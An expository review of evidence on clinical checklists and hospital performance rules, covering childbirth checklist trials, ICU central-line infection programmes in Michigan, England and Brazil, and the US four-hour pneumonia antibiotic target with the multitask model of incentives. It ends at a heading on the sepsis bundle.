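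Staff in facilities assigned to the list carried out 3.6 more practices out of 15 in the intention-to-treat analysis. Deaths did not differ significantly in the full sample, but more than nine in ten of the births came from BetterBirth, so this result adds less to BetterBirth's findings than it might seem to. In the facilities and months where observers were present, facilities with the list had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births (confidence interval 1.1 to 18.5 fewer). The complier average causal effect, which estimates the benefit where staff used the list, was 14.5 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births.

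### How the complier estimate works

Comparing births where staff used the list with births where they did not would run into the same selection problem as in the Dutch surgical hospital. The complier estimate avoids this by starting from the random draw that decided which facilities received the list. Applied to the 15 practices, it works like this:

1. Find how much the draw changed use of the list. In the Indian facilities assigned to it, staff used it at 60% of observed births, and in control facilities almost never, so the difference is about 0.6. Use was lower in Indonesia and Pakistan, but India supplied most of the observations.
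2. Find how much the draw changed practice. It raised the share of the 15 practices that staff carried out by 24 percentage points. This is the intention-to-treat estimate.
3. Assume that where staff left the list alone, they worked just as they would have done without it. The 24 points are then an average of the unknown effect at 60% of births and zero at the other 40%: 24 = 0.6 × effect + 0.4 × 0.
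4. Solve for the effect: 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 points, or 6 practices out of 15.

Kaplan and colleagues reached this figure with two regressions. The first predicted use of the list from random assignment, and the second estimated how practice changed with that predicted use. They didn't put actual use in the second regression because it would have brought back the selection problem. For deaths, they had no record of whether staff used the list at each birth, so they used each facility's rate of use across observed births.

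The assumption in step 3 is doubtful here, because the coaches did more than hand out a list. At 12 months, staff in BetterBirth's coached facilities took blood pressure at 21.7% of admissions but used the list at only 17.4%. At least 4.3% of women therefore had a reading without the list, compared with 1.1% of women in control facilities. Suppose coaching added 5 points to practice at births where nobody used the list. Then 24 = 0.6 × effect + 0.4 × 5, and the effect falls from 40 points to about 37. That figure would still include any effect of coaching at births where staff did use the list.

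The calculation also doesn't make a doubtful finding more certain, because dividing by the difference in use enlarges the estimate and its margin of error together. The estimated reduction in stillbirths grows from 9.8 to 14.5 per 1,000, but the P value is still 0.03.

### Fewer stillbirths under observation

The stillbirth result is only suggestive. Observers worked in 54 of about 160 facilities. The researchers chose those 54 for convenience or because they handled enough births, and the 30 in India were all in one region. With so few facilities, a handful with unusual death rates can shift the result.

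The observers may also have influenced what they saw. Coached staff knew which practices the observers were looking for and may have tried harder while being watched. The observers' presence alone can't explain a difference between the groups, since they were in control facilities too. But if coached staff did try harder, the benefit could have been real and still have disappeared in months without observers, which would fit the lack of a difference in the full sample.

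The analysis also tested many outcomes, which raised the chance of a false positive. After correction for this, the stillbirth result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also fits poorly with the other results for the observed months. Perinatal deaths include all stillbirths, so about ten fewer stillbirths per 1,000 should have reduced perinatal deaths by a similar amount unless more newborns died. Yet Kaplan and colleagues estimate that perinatal deaths fell by less than 3 per 1,000, with no rise in newborn deaths. Missing records or the choice of statistical model might explain the mismatch.

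The estimate is also surprisingly large. About 16 babies per 1,000 were stillborn in the three trials' facilities at the start, so 9.8 fewer would be a fall of roughly 60%. Many of the practices that improved, such as breastfeeding and taking the newborn's temperature, come too late to prevent a stillbirth. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that blood pressure checks may have helped by detecting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. But at two months, BetterBirth's observers saw staff give magnesium sulphate, the standard drug for preventing the seizures it causes, to 1 of 1,259 women in coached facilities and 3 of 1,304 in control facilities. Their other suggestion, better use of oxytocin, is more plausible. Staff often gave oxytocin before the birth to speed up labour, which can deprive the baby of oxygen if nobody controls the dose. Staff in coached facilities did this much less.

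A smaller benefit is more plausible. *Impact of the WHO safe childbirth checklist on birth attendant behavior* (Fernández-Elorriaga, Fifield and Semrau, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and estimated that the checklist reduced stillbirths by 11%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 20%. At the rate in the three trials, that would be about two fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births. BetterBirth found 19 stillbirths per 1,000 with coaching and 20 without, which is compatible with an effect of that size.

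### Why better practice did not save more lives

Semrau and colleagues nevertheless argue that the practices work, partly because the benefits of measures such as clean hands are well established. They also looked at 3,274 of the observed births and found that babies were less likely to die when staff had carried out more of the list. Each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds of death in the first week among babies born alive.

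That association can't be mostly cause and effect. Even at 12 months, staff in the coached facilities were carrying out 3.2 more of the 18 practices than staff in the control facilities. If each practice cut the odds of death by 22%, the odds in coached facilities should have been less than half those in control facilities (0.78^3.2 = 0.45). But 31 newborns per 1,000 died in the first week in coached facilities and 28 in control facilities, a difference that chance could explain. Semrau and colleagues acknowledge that a high count of practices may simply be a sign of a better facility. Sometimes staff skip a practice because the baby has died. Babies who weren't weighed were three times as likely to die as those who were, because staff generally don't weigh a baby who dies soon after birth.

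Missing supplies do not clearly explain why BetterBirth failed to reduce deaths. BetterBirth provided no supplies, and at the start the facilities had about 21 of 28 essential items on average. But *Unpacking the null* (Delaney, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared death rates, which varied up to sevenfold, across the 120 facilities and found that those with more supplies did not have fewer deaths. Semrau and colleagues also found no clear link between deaths and the number of supplies laid out at the bedside. *Does the safe childbirth checklist (SCC) program save newborn lives?* (Varghese, Copas and colleagues, 2019) compared matched districts in Rajasthan and found that stillbirths and very early newborn deaths fell after a programme that combined the list with coaching, medicines and equipment. The districts were not assigned at random, and the effect of the supplies can't be separated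 from that of the rest of the programme.

Lack of skill is a better explanation, although nobody measured it directly. The observers recorded whether staff carried out a practice, not how well. Measuring blood pressure helps only if someone reads the result correctly, recognises the danger and treats it, and the figures for magnesium sulphate suggest that treatment rarely followed. A bag and mask were ready at more than 95% of births in both groups, but they save a baby only if the nurse can use them.

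The facilities often could not provide the care women needed either. Fewer than 1% of births in the trial's facilities were by caesarean. Staff sent about 6% of women to other hospitals, and the researchers did not know what care they received there. Half of the women gave birth within two hours of arriving, so staff had little time to act on anything they found in the admission checks. Delaney and colleagues raise the possibility that no programme could greatly reduce deaths in facilities with so few caesareans, and that women should not give birth in them.

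Some researchers think staff did too few of the practices on the list. Staff did more than 85% of them in fewer than a fifth of the births that Semrau and colleagues studied, and deaths were lowest among those births. Programmes in Namibia and two other Indian states that got above 85% reported substantial falls in deaths. Staff may need to pass such a threshold before deaths fall, but facilities that reach it probably differ in other ways too. And if 42 days of coaching aren't enough for a facility to reach it, the threshold is of limited use to a health ministry with thousands of facilities.

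The evidence most strongly suggests that the items on the checklist were not the limiting factor. Staff were leaving out steps that can save lives, and the programme got them to do many more of these steps. But a step that is useful in general can still make little difference where the next one, such as treatment or surgery, is missing.

The trial may also offer weak evidence of displacement. In the third of facilities with the fewest births, Delaney and colleagues estimate that perinatal mortality during intensive coaching was 17 per 1,000 with the programme and 38 without it, excluding patients sent elsewhere. They suggest that staff with fewer patients had more time and attention for new practices. If that benefit was real and there was no overall benefit in the same months, busier facilities may have done worse with the list than without it, perhaps because it took staff away from something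 more urgent. A typical shift in the observed facilities had only one or two birth attendants. But the researchers looked for subgroups after the main result was null, the pattern disappeared when coaching tapered off, and nobody recorded what busy staff stopped doing.

A trial in Kenya and Uganda, which Kaplan and colleagues cite, gives a better idea of what might work. Facilities in both groups had a version of the childbirth list, but only one group also received team training, including simulated emergencies, and help with improving care. Fewer premature and underweight babies died in that group. *Effectiveness of the World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist (WHO-SCC)* (Millogo, Kourouma and colleagues, 2021) describes another trial, under way in sub-Saharan Africa, which again compares matched pairs of facilities. BetterBirth's coaches, who were trained nurses, made about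 2,500 day-long visits. No trial has compared this coaching with having the nurses spend the same days teaching staff to revive newborns.

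## Checklists in intensive care

The childbirth list addresses seven causes of death, but the checklist with perhaps the best claim to have saved lives aims only to keep bacteria out of central lines. A central line is a tube that ends in a large vein or near the heart, and staff in intensive care units (ICUs) use it to give drugs and monitor patients. Bacteria that get in along the line go straight into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that central lines caused 80,000 bloodstream infections a year in the United States and, as a result, up to 28,000 deaths in ICUs. It also reports that Michigan ICUs in its own study, the Keystone project, cut these infections by two-thirds.

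### The Keystone project

The project picked five steps from official US guidance because they seemed to prevent the most infections and to be the easiest to adopt:

1. Wash your hands.
2. Use full sterile barriers, such as a gown, gloves and large drapes, while inserting the line.
3. Clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine.
4. Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
5. Take out lines that the patient no longer needs.

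The checklist came with many other measures. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and the researchers trained them through fortnightly conference calls, coaching and statewide meetings twice a year. Units set up a cart with all the supplies for inserting a line. Colleagues stopped the procedure if someone skipped a step, except in emergencies. People usually describe this as nurses stopping doctors, though Pronovost and colleagues don't specify who did it. Infection-control staff from outside the ICU counted the infections, and the teams received the results at monthly and quarterly meetings. The same units also introduced a daily goals sheet, measures against pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and a programme to improve safety culture.

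The study covered 103 ICUs, which held 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds. The rates below are infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between hospitals.

| Period | Median unit's rate | Rate that three-quarters of units did not exceed | Rate relative to baseline (95% confidence interval) |
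|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.00 |
| During introduction | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.76 (0.57 to 1.01) |
| 0–3 months after | 0 | 3.0 | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.81) |
| 7–9 months after | 0 | 2.1 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.65) |
| 16–18 months after | 0 | 2.4 | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.50) |

A median of zero means only that at least half the units reported no infections in that quarter. The typical unit had recorded two in its baseline quarter. The average rate across units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. It started far above the median because some units had very high rates, which can easily happen by chance in a small unit. Some units in small hospitals had 75 catheter-days in a quarter, so a single infection would produce a rate of 13. The modelled fall of 66% is a better summary than the median or the average.

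The study had no comparison group. Pronovost and colleagues considered randomisation impossible because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, but the infection rate fell even further, by 85%, in the 53 that reported continuously from the start. Nobody watched staff insert lines, so the study can't show how often they followed the five steps.

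There are still good reasons to think the effect was real. Units started at different times, so a seasonal dip is an unlikely explanation, and Pronovost and colleagues report that infections did not fall as much outside Michigan in the same period. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes two later studies with comparison groups. In one, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Keystone hospitals than in 364 others in the region, though deaths within 30 days did not. In the other, a cluster-randomised trial outside Keystone, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. Both studies tested the whole programme, so neither shows what the checklist contributed.

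### Matching Michigan

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat the success between April 2009 and March 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. More than 200 ICUs joined in four successive groups. The first group of adult units started with an average of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and by the end the average for all adult units was 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's final figure. Researchers using a before-after study would have attributed the 60% reduction to the programme.

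The groups joined at different times, so the evaluators could compare units in the programme with units still waiting to join. Infections fell just as fast in the waiting units, and each new group started at roughly the rate the previous group had reached in the programme. Infections that patients picked up before intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel too. Some wider cause was reducing infections across English hospitals, and nobody could show that the programme reduced them further.

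A trend this steep can look like a successful intervention. England's 60% fall took about a year and a half. At the same pace, infections would fall by about 68% over the roughly 21 months between Keystone's baseline and its final measurements, and Keystone reported 66%. This doesn't mean that a trend produced Keystone's result, since there is no sign that Michigan's neighbours improved as quickly. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite 20 years of data showing that central-line infections fell steeply from 1990 onward, so an underlying trend probably accounts for some of Keystone's reduction.

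The same five steps were very likely one cause of the English trend. The health department had promoted almost identical instructions since 2007, and hospitals had been under pressure to reduce infections for years before that. Units waiting to join also knew what the programme recommended. They were therefore a poor control group, and the evaluation may have underestimated the programme's effect. The evaluation is better evidence that hospitals can adopt the steps without a special programme than that the steps don't work.

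Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English ICUs, 17 of which were in the programme. Staff thought the programme had transformed care in one unit, strengthened existing efforts in five, and changed little in the other 11. Hygiene was mostly very good in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, but hardly anyone used the checklist as intended. Staff in only eight of the 17 programme units understood that they should go through it while inserting the line, rather than fill it in afterwards as an audit form, and staff in only two consistently did so.

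The unit that changed most had learned from its own data that its infection rate was far worse than staff had assumed. A determined senior doctor then had a senior nurse watch line insertions, including his own, and encouraged her to interrupt. Elsewhere, a junior doctor described inserting lines with gloves as his only precaution, because his consultant did it that way and arguing would ruin the day. A checklist is unlikely to help in that situation unless someone senior backs the person holding it.

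Some staff also complained that the programme displaced other work. They could not see why it focused on central lines in ICUs when pneumonia from ventilators, or lines on other wards, seemed more pressing to them. One senior nurse said that managers' emails chasing missing data had reduced the work to box-ticking, and that interest in how staff inserted lines had disappeared. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether other patients received worse care as a result.

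Spanish data also hint at displacement. According to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a programme in 192 Spanish ICUs halved the risk of these infections in 18 months. In one region, infections from some other types of line then became more common on ordinary wards and less common in intensive care. Displacement could explain this, but so could greater use of those lines on the wards.

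### A broader list in Brazil

The largest randomised test of a checklist in intensive care, CHECKLIST-ICU, used a much broader list. *A cluster randomized trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention* (Cavalcanti, 2015), the trial's protocol, called the existing evidence on checklists "unreliable and inconclusive". The trial randomly assigned 59 Brazilian ICUs to the intervention and 59 to usual care.

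*Effect of a quality improvement intervention with daily round checklists, goal setting* (Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues, 2016) reports outcomes for 6,761 patients who stayed in intensive care for more than 48 hours. In the intervention units, doctors, nurses and other staff went through a checklist for every patient on the daily round and agreed goals for the day. Someone then prompted the clinicians to follow up. The checklist included blood clots, pneumonia, infections from central lines and urinary catheters, nutrition, pain relief, sedation, ventilator settings, sepsis and antibiotics.

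In the units that used the checklist, 32.9% of patients died in hospital within 60 days, compared with 34.8% in the others. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate. The adjusted odds of death were 1.02 times those under usual care, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.26. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the checklist saved lives. But starting from a death rate of 34.8%, the interval includes anything from about four fewer deaths per 100 patients, which would be a very large benefit, to about five more.

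Six of 20 secondary outcomes improved. Staff used gentle ventilator settings and avoided heavy sedation more often, used fewer central lines and urinary catheters, and rated teamwork and safety more highly. The researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The changes were also modest. *A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* (Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues, 2015), an earlier summary of the results, reported that use fell by 14% for urinary catheters and 10% for central lines. It described adherence to the intervention as good, so poor adherence probably does not explain the result.

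### Narrow and broad lists

Differences in what researchers counted explain part of why narrow checklists appear to work and broad ones don't. Keystone counted infections, and even a success as large as Keystone's would not have been detectable in a trial that counted deaths.

If 1,000 patients each had a central line for a week, and infections occurred at Michigan's median baseline rate of 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days, there would be about 19 infections (7 × 2.7). Cutting them by 66% would prevent about 12. The US estimates of 80,000 infections and up to 28,000 deaths imply that at most 35% of infections are fatal, so preventing 12 would save at most about four lives, or 0.4 per 100 patients. The Brazilian trial's margin of error was roughly ten times as large as this effect.

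The Brazilian researchers counted central-line infections as a secondary outcome and found no significant difference. But a daily round is a bad time to prevent these infections, because most of the lines are already in and only the last of Keystone's five steps, removing unnecessary lines, is still possible. If the infection rate per catheter-day stayed the same, 10% fewer days with a line would mean about 10% fewer infections, which a trial of this size would probably not detect.

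The narrow list still has advantages. All five of its steps act on the same harm, and an observer can see at once whether a doctor has put on a gown. Many items on the Brazilian list required judgement, such as whether a patient was ready to breathe without a ventilator, and a doctor who is reminded to consider that question may still get the answer wrong. Staff can also tell whether a narrow list is working by checking a single number. Death rates are a much less useful guide because they depend on so many things besides the items on a unit's list.

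The childbirth trial in India fits the same pattern, as its checklist covered 28 practices and deaths did not fall. But the favourable result for the narrow list comes mainly from a before-after study, while both broad lists were tested in randomised trials, which are more rigorous. No trial has compared a narrow list with a broad one in similar hospitals. Even if the narrow list is better at preventing the harm it targets, it does not protect patients from other harms.

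### The list or the programme around it

In 2011 Dixon-Woods, the sociologist Charles Bosk and colleagues, including Pronovost, published an account of why Keystone had worked. They describe the checklist as a useful reminder that played a minor role. They argue that doctors and nurses had ignored good guidelines for years, so something else must have persuaded them to change.

"Explaining Michigan" proposes six mechanisms to explain the project's results. Units felt pressure to keep up with each other, and regular meetings and calls connected them closely enough for that pressure to work. The project became somewhat like a social movement, in which staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve themselves. Several interventions together made staff more committed to improving, and regular infection counts made it hard to deny that a unit had a problem. The project's leaders mostly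 relied on persuasion but occasionally threatened sanctions against units that lagged behind.

One detail in the original study supports them. When Keystone began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals put chlorhexidine in the kits their ICUs used for central lines. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and within six weeks 56 hospitals did. A checklist can remind doctors to use chlorhexidine, but hospitals still have to stock it.

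Matching Michigan can also seem to support the theory. It copied most of Keystone's components but little of the community around them. Each group of units had two training events, then never met again, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined. Many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. If the community was what mattered in Michigan, one would expect roughly the disappointing result that Matching Michigan had.

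However, that argument is hard to square with the English units, which reached Michigan's infection rate without the community and mostly without using the checklist properly. Dixon-Woods and colleagues accept that English hospitals improved by some other route. They also concede that their account of Michigan may be wrong, since nobody studied the units' behaviour at the time and the theory came afterwards. The most reasonable reading is that the five steps prevent infections and that hospitals can get staff to follow them in several ways. The checklist is one, though probably a weak one when used alone.

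As with training and the surgical checklist, only a study that varies the two parts separately can settle how much each contributes. Researchers could randomly assign ICUs to one of four groups, which would get the list alone, the programme alone, both, or neither. The programme would consist of coaching, meetings and feedback on infections. Suppose the four groups ended with these invented rates per 1,000 catheter-days:

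| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| With the list | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The list would then prevent 0.2 infections per 1,000 catheter-days on its own and 0.4 as part of the programme. The programme without the list would prevent 1.4. A hospital that could afford only one should choose the programme, unless it cost at least seven times as much as the list. If the list alone prevented 1.4 and the programme without it prevented 0.2, the coaching would be a poor use of money.

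Feedback may deserve a test separate from the checklist. *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters*, a French guideline, suggests that units have fewer infections when they belong to a surveillance network, which collects and compares infection counts. The evidence comes from non-randomised studies, but if the guideline is right, counting infections and reporting them back might account for part of the benefit that people credit to the checklist.

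Such a trial would also need observers, which Keystone lacked, to record whether staff follow the five steps, and people outside the units to count infections by a common definition. Consistent counting matters because a unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that units in Matching Michigan varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

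The trial would have to be large, because infections are now rare. At a rate of 1.5 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would need about 146,000 catheter-days with the checklist and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter. Keystone's units averaged about 190 catheter-days a month, so this would take roughly 130 units for a year, and more after allowing for differences between units. That is fewer units than joined Matching Michigan. Hospitals still use the weaker before-after design. *Reducing Central Line‐Associated Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Deng, Yue and colleagues, July 2026) uses it to evaluate a nurse-led flowchart for the care of central lines in five adult ICUs.

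## Hospital rules on pneumonia and sepsis

Staff in English intensive care units complained that a programme on central-line infections drew attention away from other infections, but nobody measured whether it did. From 2004, hospitals across the US reported how many pneumonia patients had received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Emergency doctors complained that this reporting rule pushed them to treat people before diagnosing them, and several US research teams tested whether it did.

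### How four hours became the target

Guidelines had previously allowed eight hours. The evidence for a shorter limit came from the records of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that covers most older people. Houck, Bratzler and colleagues studied a national random sample of 18,209 patients over 65 who were in hospital with pneumonia in 1998 and 1999, in *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients hospitalized with community-acquired pneumonia* (2004). Among the 13,771 who had not taken antibiotics before they arrived, 11.6% of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 15% lower for those treated within four hours (odds ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.76 to 0.95). If the delay caused the whole difference in death rates, treating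 about 90 patients sooner would save one life.

According to Miller (2006), in *Antibiotic Timing in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Medicare studies had also linked antibiotics within two hours to higher mortality. The early antibiotics are unlikely to have caused these deaths. Doctors probably treated the sickest patients first, which would mean that the time to treatment partly reflects the patient's condition. This could distort the four-hour comparison too, because someone who arrives confused and without a cough takes longer to diagnose and may be more likely to die however fast the antibiotics come.

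The Infectious Diseases Society of America's 2003 guidelines recommended starting antibiotics within four hours of arrival for patients hospitalized with pneumonia. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, scored hospitals on meeting this limit and published the scores. Few hospitals took part in public reporting at first. According to CMS's *Improving Quality of Care During Inpatient Hospital Stays* (2011), Congress then cut the annual payment increase by 0.4 percentage points, and later by 2 points, for hospitals that didn't report, and participation rose to 99%. Hospitals that reported avoided the cut even if their scores were low.

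Robert Wachter, a hospital doctor who wrote about the rule for the Society of Hospital Medicine, objects that nobody tested the measure in practice or consulted the emergency doctors who would have to meet it. He adds that many of the people who proposed and endorsed it had also done the research behind it.

The scoring method added to the problem because hospitals calculated the share of adults *discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia* who had received their first dose in time. Suppose a breathless patient has been waiting for three and a half hours and might have either pneumonia or heart failure. If the doctor waits for more tests and it is pneumonia, the hospital's score falls, but if the doctor gives antibiotics and it is heart failure, the patient isn't counted. A doctor who wanted a good score would therefore give antibiotics in every doubtful case.

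NEJM Clinician summarised a survey of 129 heads of academic emergency departments, 90 of whom replied. Of these, 37% said their departments tried to meet the standard by giving antibiotics before chest X-ray results were available, and 41% said theirs moved patients with suspected pneumonia up the queue. Other patients presumably waited longer, though the survey didn't measure this.

### Two hospitals and a national survey

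*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with pneumonia in the first half of 2003 with those admitted in the first half of 2005. *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) made a similar comparison at a Baltimore hospital and checked each diagnosis against criteria fixed in advance.

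| | Eight-hour standard | Four-hour standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Kanwar and colleagues** | | |
| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| No abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Pneumonia still the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Average number of antibiotics per patient | 1.39 | 1.66 |
| **Welker and colleagues** | | |
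| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 255 | 293 |
| Met the criteria at admission | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| Met the criteria at discharge | 62.0% | 53.9% |
| Average time to first dose | 167 minutes | 158 minutes |

In the first hospital, the number of patients whose pneumonia diagnosis did not hold up rose from about 48 to about 131. In Baltimore, chance could explain the change at discharge but not the change at admission. O'Reilly (2008), in *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use*, reported that doctors had become 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia, but that figure comes from misreading an odds ratio. The share of patients who did not meet the criteria rose from 54.1% to 66.2%, a relative increase of 22%. The Baltimore patients got antibiotics hardly any faster, so the hospital seems to have lost accuracy for almost no gain. This also makes it less obvious that haste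 caused the loss.

Both studies compare patients before and after a change, so anything else that changed over the same period could explain their results. They also include only patients whom doctors admitted with pneumonia, so they leave out anyone whose pneumonia was missed. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia more readily will wrongly diagnose it more often but will also miss fewer cases. Kanwar and colleagues' hospital had about 188 confirmed cases in 2005, up from 151 in 2003. Some of the additional patients may be people the hospital would previously have sent home, or 2005 may have been a worse year for pneumonia.

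*Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (Friedberg et al., 2009) avoided this problem by looking at everyone who came to an emergency department with symptoms such as a cough or shortness of breath. It used a nationally representative survey with records of 13,042 such visits between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia at 10% of visits before public reporting began and 11% afterwards, and they gave antibiotics at 34% of visits before and 35% afterwards. Chance could account for both changes. Waiting times rose by 11 minutes for these patients and by 6 minutes for everyone else. One would expect the opposite if hospitals were seeing patients with suspected pneumonia ahead of others.

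The survey didn't record whether diagnoses were correct, but it would probably still have shown a national change as large as the one Kanwar and colleagues found. If doctors diagnosed pneumonia at 100 of every 1,000 visits and were right about 76 of them, a fall in accuracy to 59% would mean 129 diagnoses, or about 13% of visits, unless doctors were also missing more real cases. In the survey, doctors diagnosed pneumonia at 11% of visits.

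A survey of this size could not reliably detect a rise of half a percentage point in the share of patients mistakenly diagnosed with pneumonia. Americans made about 8 million such visits a year, so a rise that small would still mean 40,000 more misdiagnosed people a year.

The results may also differ because the hospitals faced different pressures. Kanwar and colleagues describe a standard that insurers had linked to hospitals' pay. In the national study, every hospital published its score, but an unknown number had pay that depended on it. Friedberg and colleagues cite a study of a pilot scheme that paid hospitals for good scores, in which higher-scoring hospitals gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and other conditions that did not require them. The hospitals had volunteered for the pilot, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that payment distorts care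 more than publicity does.

The rule probably worsened diagnosis in some hospitals, but it probably did not transform emergency care across the country. Whether it did net harm even in the affected hospitals depends on how much early treatment helps. The most favourable reading of the Medicare study is that early antibiotics cause the whole 1.1-point difference in deaths. In Kanwar and colleagues' hospital, the share of patients treated within four hours rose by 12 points, or about 23 of its 188 confirmed cases. If so, treating those 23 people sooner would prevent 23 × 0.011 = 0.25 deaths in six months, or one death every two years.

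Over the same two years, the hospital would admit about 330 more people with a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, if the rule caused the whole increase. Most of them presumably had some other illness, which doctors may have recognised late. Antibiotics also carry risks. O'Reilly mentions a study that linked overuse under the rule to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. If one of the 330 died because of the wrong diagnosis, that would cancel the rule's benefit. Kanwar and colleagues found no difference in deaths, but 518 patients are far too few to detect effects of this size.

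CMS could have settled much of this in 2004 by bringing hospitals into the scheme in random order and recording deaths and antibiotic use among all patients with respiratory symptoms.

### Loosening and retiring the rule

In April 2007, before the national results came out, the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of care, switched its endorsement from the four-hour limit to a six-hour one. Bromley and Franklin, in *Joint Commission to extend time to antibiotic administration*, explain that doctors could now also record "diagnostic uncertainty", which removed the patient from the score. This reduced the incentive to treat doubtful cases as a precaution.

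Dale Bratzler, who had worked on the Medicare study, accepted in *Antibiotic timeframe now six hours* (2007) that, to meet the target, hospitals had given antibiotics to people who didn't need them. In March 2008, he told O'Reilly that it made "no sense at all" to say the measure pushed doctors towards diagnosing pneumonia, and that one hospital's experience didn't prove a systematic problem. The second point is fair, but the first is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2007.

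CMS kept the four-hour version until 1 January 2009, 20 months after the forum had dropped it. According to a CMS memo, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008), the measure was already part of the payment programme for 2008 and 2009, so the agency had to wait for the next annual rule. In the same memo, CMS retired a measure of whether hospitals checked patients' oxygen levels. Nearly every hospital scored close to 100% on it, and CMS decided that reporting it was no longer worth the work. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Program Final Rule for Acute Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Policies* records that CMS retired the antibiotic-timing measure altogether in its rule for 2012. By then, the number of measures hospitals had to report had grown from 10 to 76.

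Friedberg and colleagues thought their results did not justify loosening the rule, but AAEM's *Time to antibiotics* (2023), a review by the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, rates the rule as inappropriate. It counts five studies against the rule, but some are surveys of what emergency doctors thought would happen, and the academy represents the doctors who disliked the rule. Even so, loosening the rule was sensible, because the evidence for the rule's benefit was also weak and patients with obvious pneumonia could still get antibiotics at once.

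### When rewarding one task harms another

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the multitask model, a general model of this problem. In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. If the employer rewards the measured task, the worker does more of it. The effect on the other task depends on whether the two compete for the same effort.

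As an invented example, take an emergency doctor who puts *x* units of effort into treating patients quickly and *y* units into working out what is wrong with them. Each unit of either is worth 12 to her, because she cares about her patients. The effort costs her

½*x*² + ½*y*² + *cxy*

The first two terms mean that each task gets harder the more of it she does. The number *c* measures how much the tasks compete. When *c* is above zero, work on one makes work on the other more costly, as happens when both have to fit into the same few minutes. She adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it is worth:

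*x* + *cy* = 12 and *y* + *cx* = 12

If *c* is 0.5, the doctor puts 8 units of effort into each task. The hospital then adds a reward of 3 for each unit of speed and nothing for accurate diagnosis, which is much harder to score. The first equation becomes *x* + 0.5*y* = 15 and the second stays the same, so her effort rises to 12 on speed and falls to 6 on diagnosis. She cares about diagnosis as much as before and works harder overall, but her patients are worse off if a unit of diagnosis is worth more than twice as much to them as a unit of speed. The two lost units of diagnosis are the displaced work that the net-effect formula subtracts.

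If *c* is zero, the reward causes no displacement. The doctor starts with 12 units on each task, and the reward raises speed to 15 while leaving diagnosis at 12. If *c* is below zero, each task makes the other easier, so the reward increases both.

Hospitals could meet the four-hour target by cutting assessments short, which sacrificed diagnosis for speed, or by reorganising the front desk so that everybody saw a doctor sooner, which could speed up pneumonia treatment and still leave time for tests. Friedberg and colleagues found some sign of the second pattern. In the fifth of hospitals with the highest scores, patients with respiratory symptoms waited 38 minutes on average, against 66 minutes in the lowest fifth, and patients with other complaints waited 38 minutes against 69. These differences suggest that a good score often went with a department that worked well for everyone, but they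 don't show that the rule shortened anyone's wait, since waits were rising nationally.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes weaken or drop the reward for a measured task when an unmeasured one matters enough. Similarly, Wachter and his co-authors suggest treating all hospital scores from 80% to 100% as equally good. A hospital at 85% would then gain nothing by rushing its most doubtful cases, while one at 50% would still have a reason to improve.

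### The sepsis bundle

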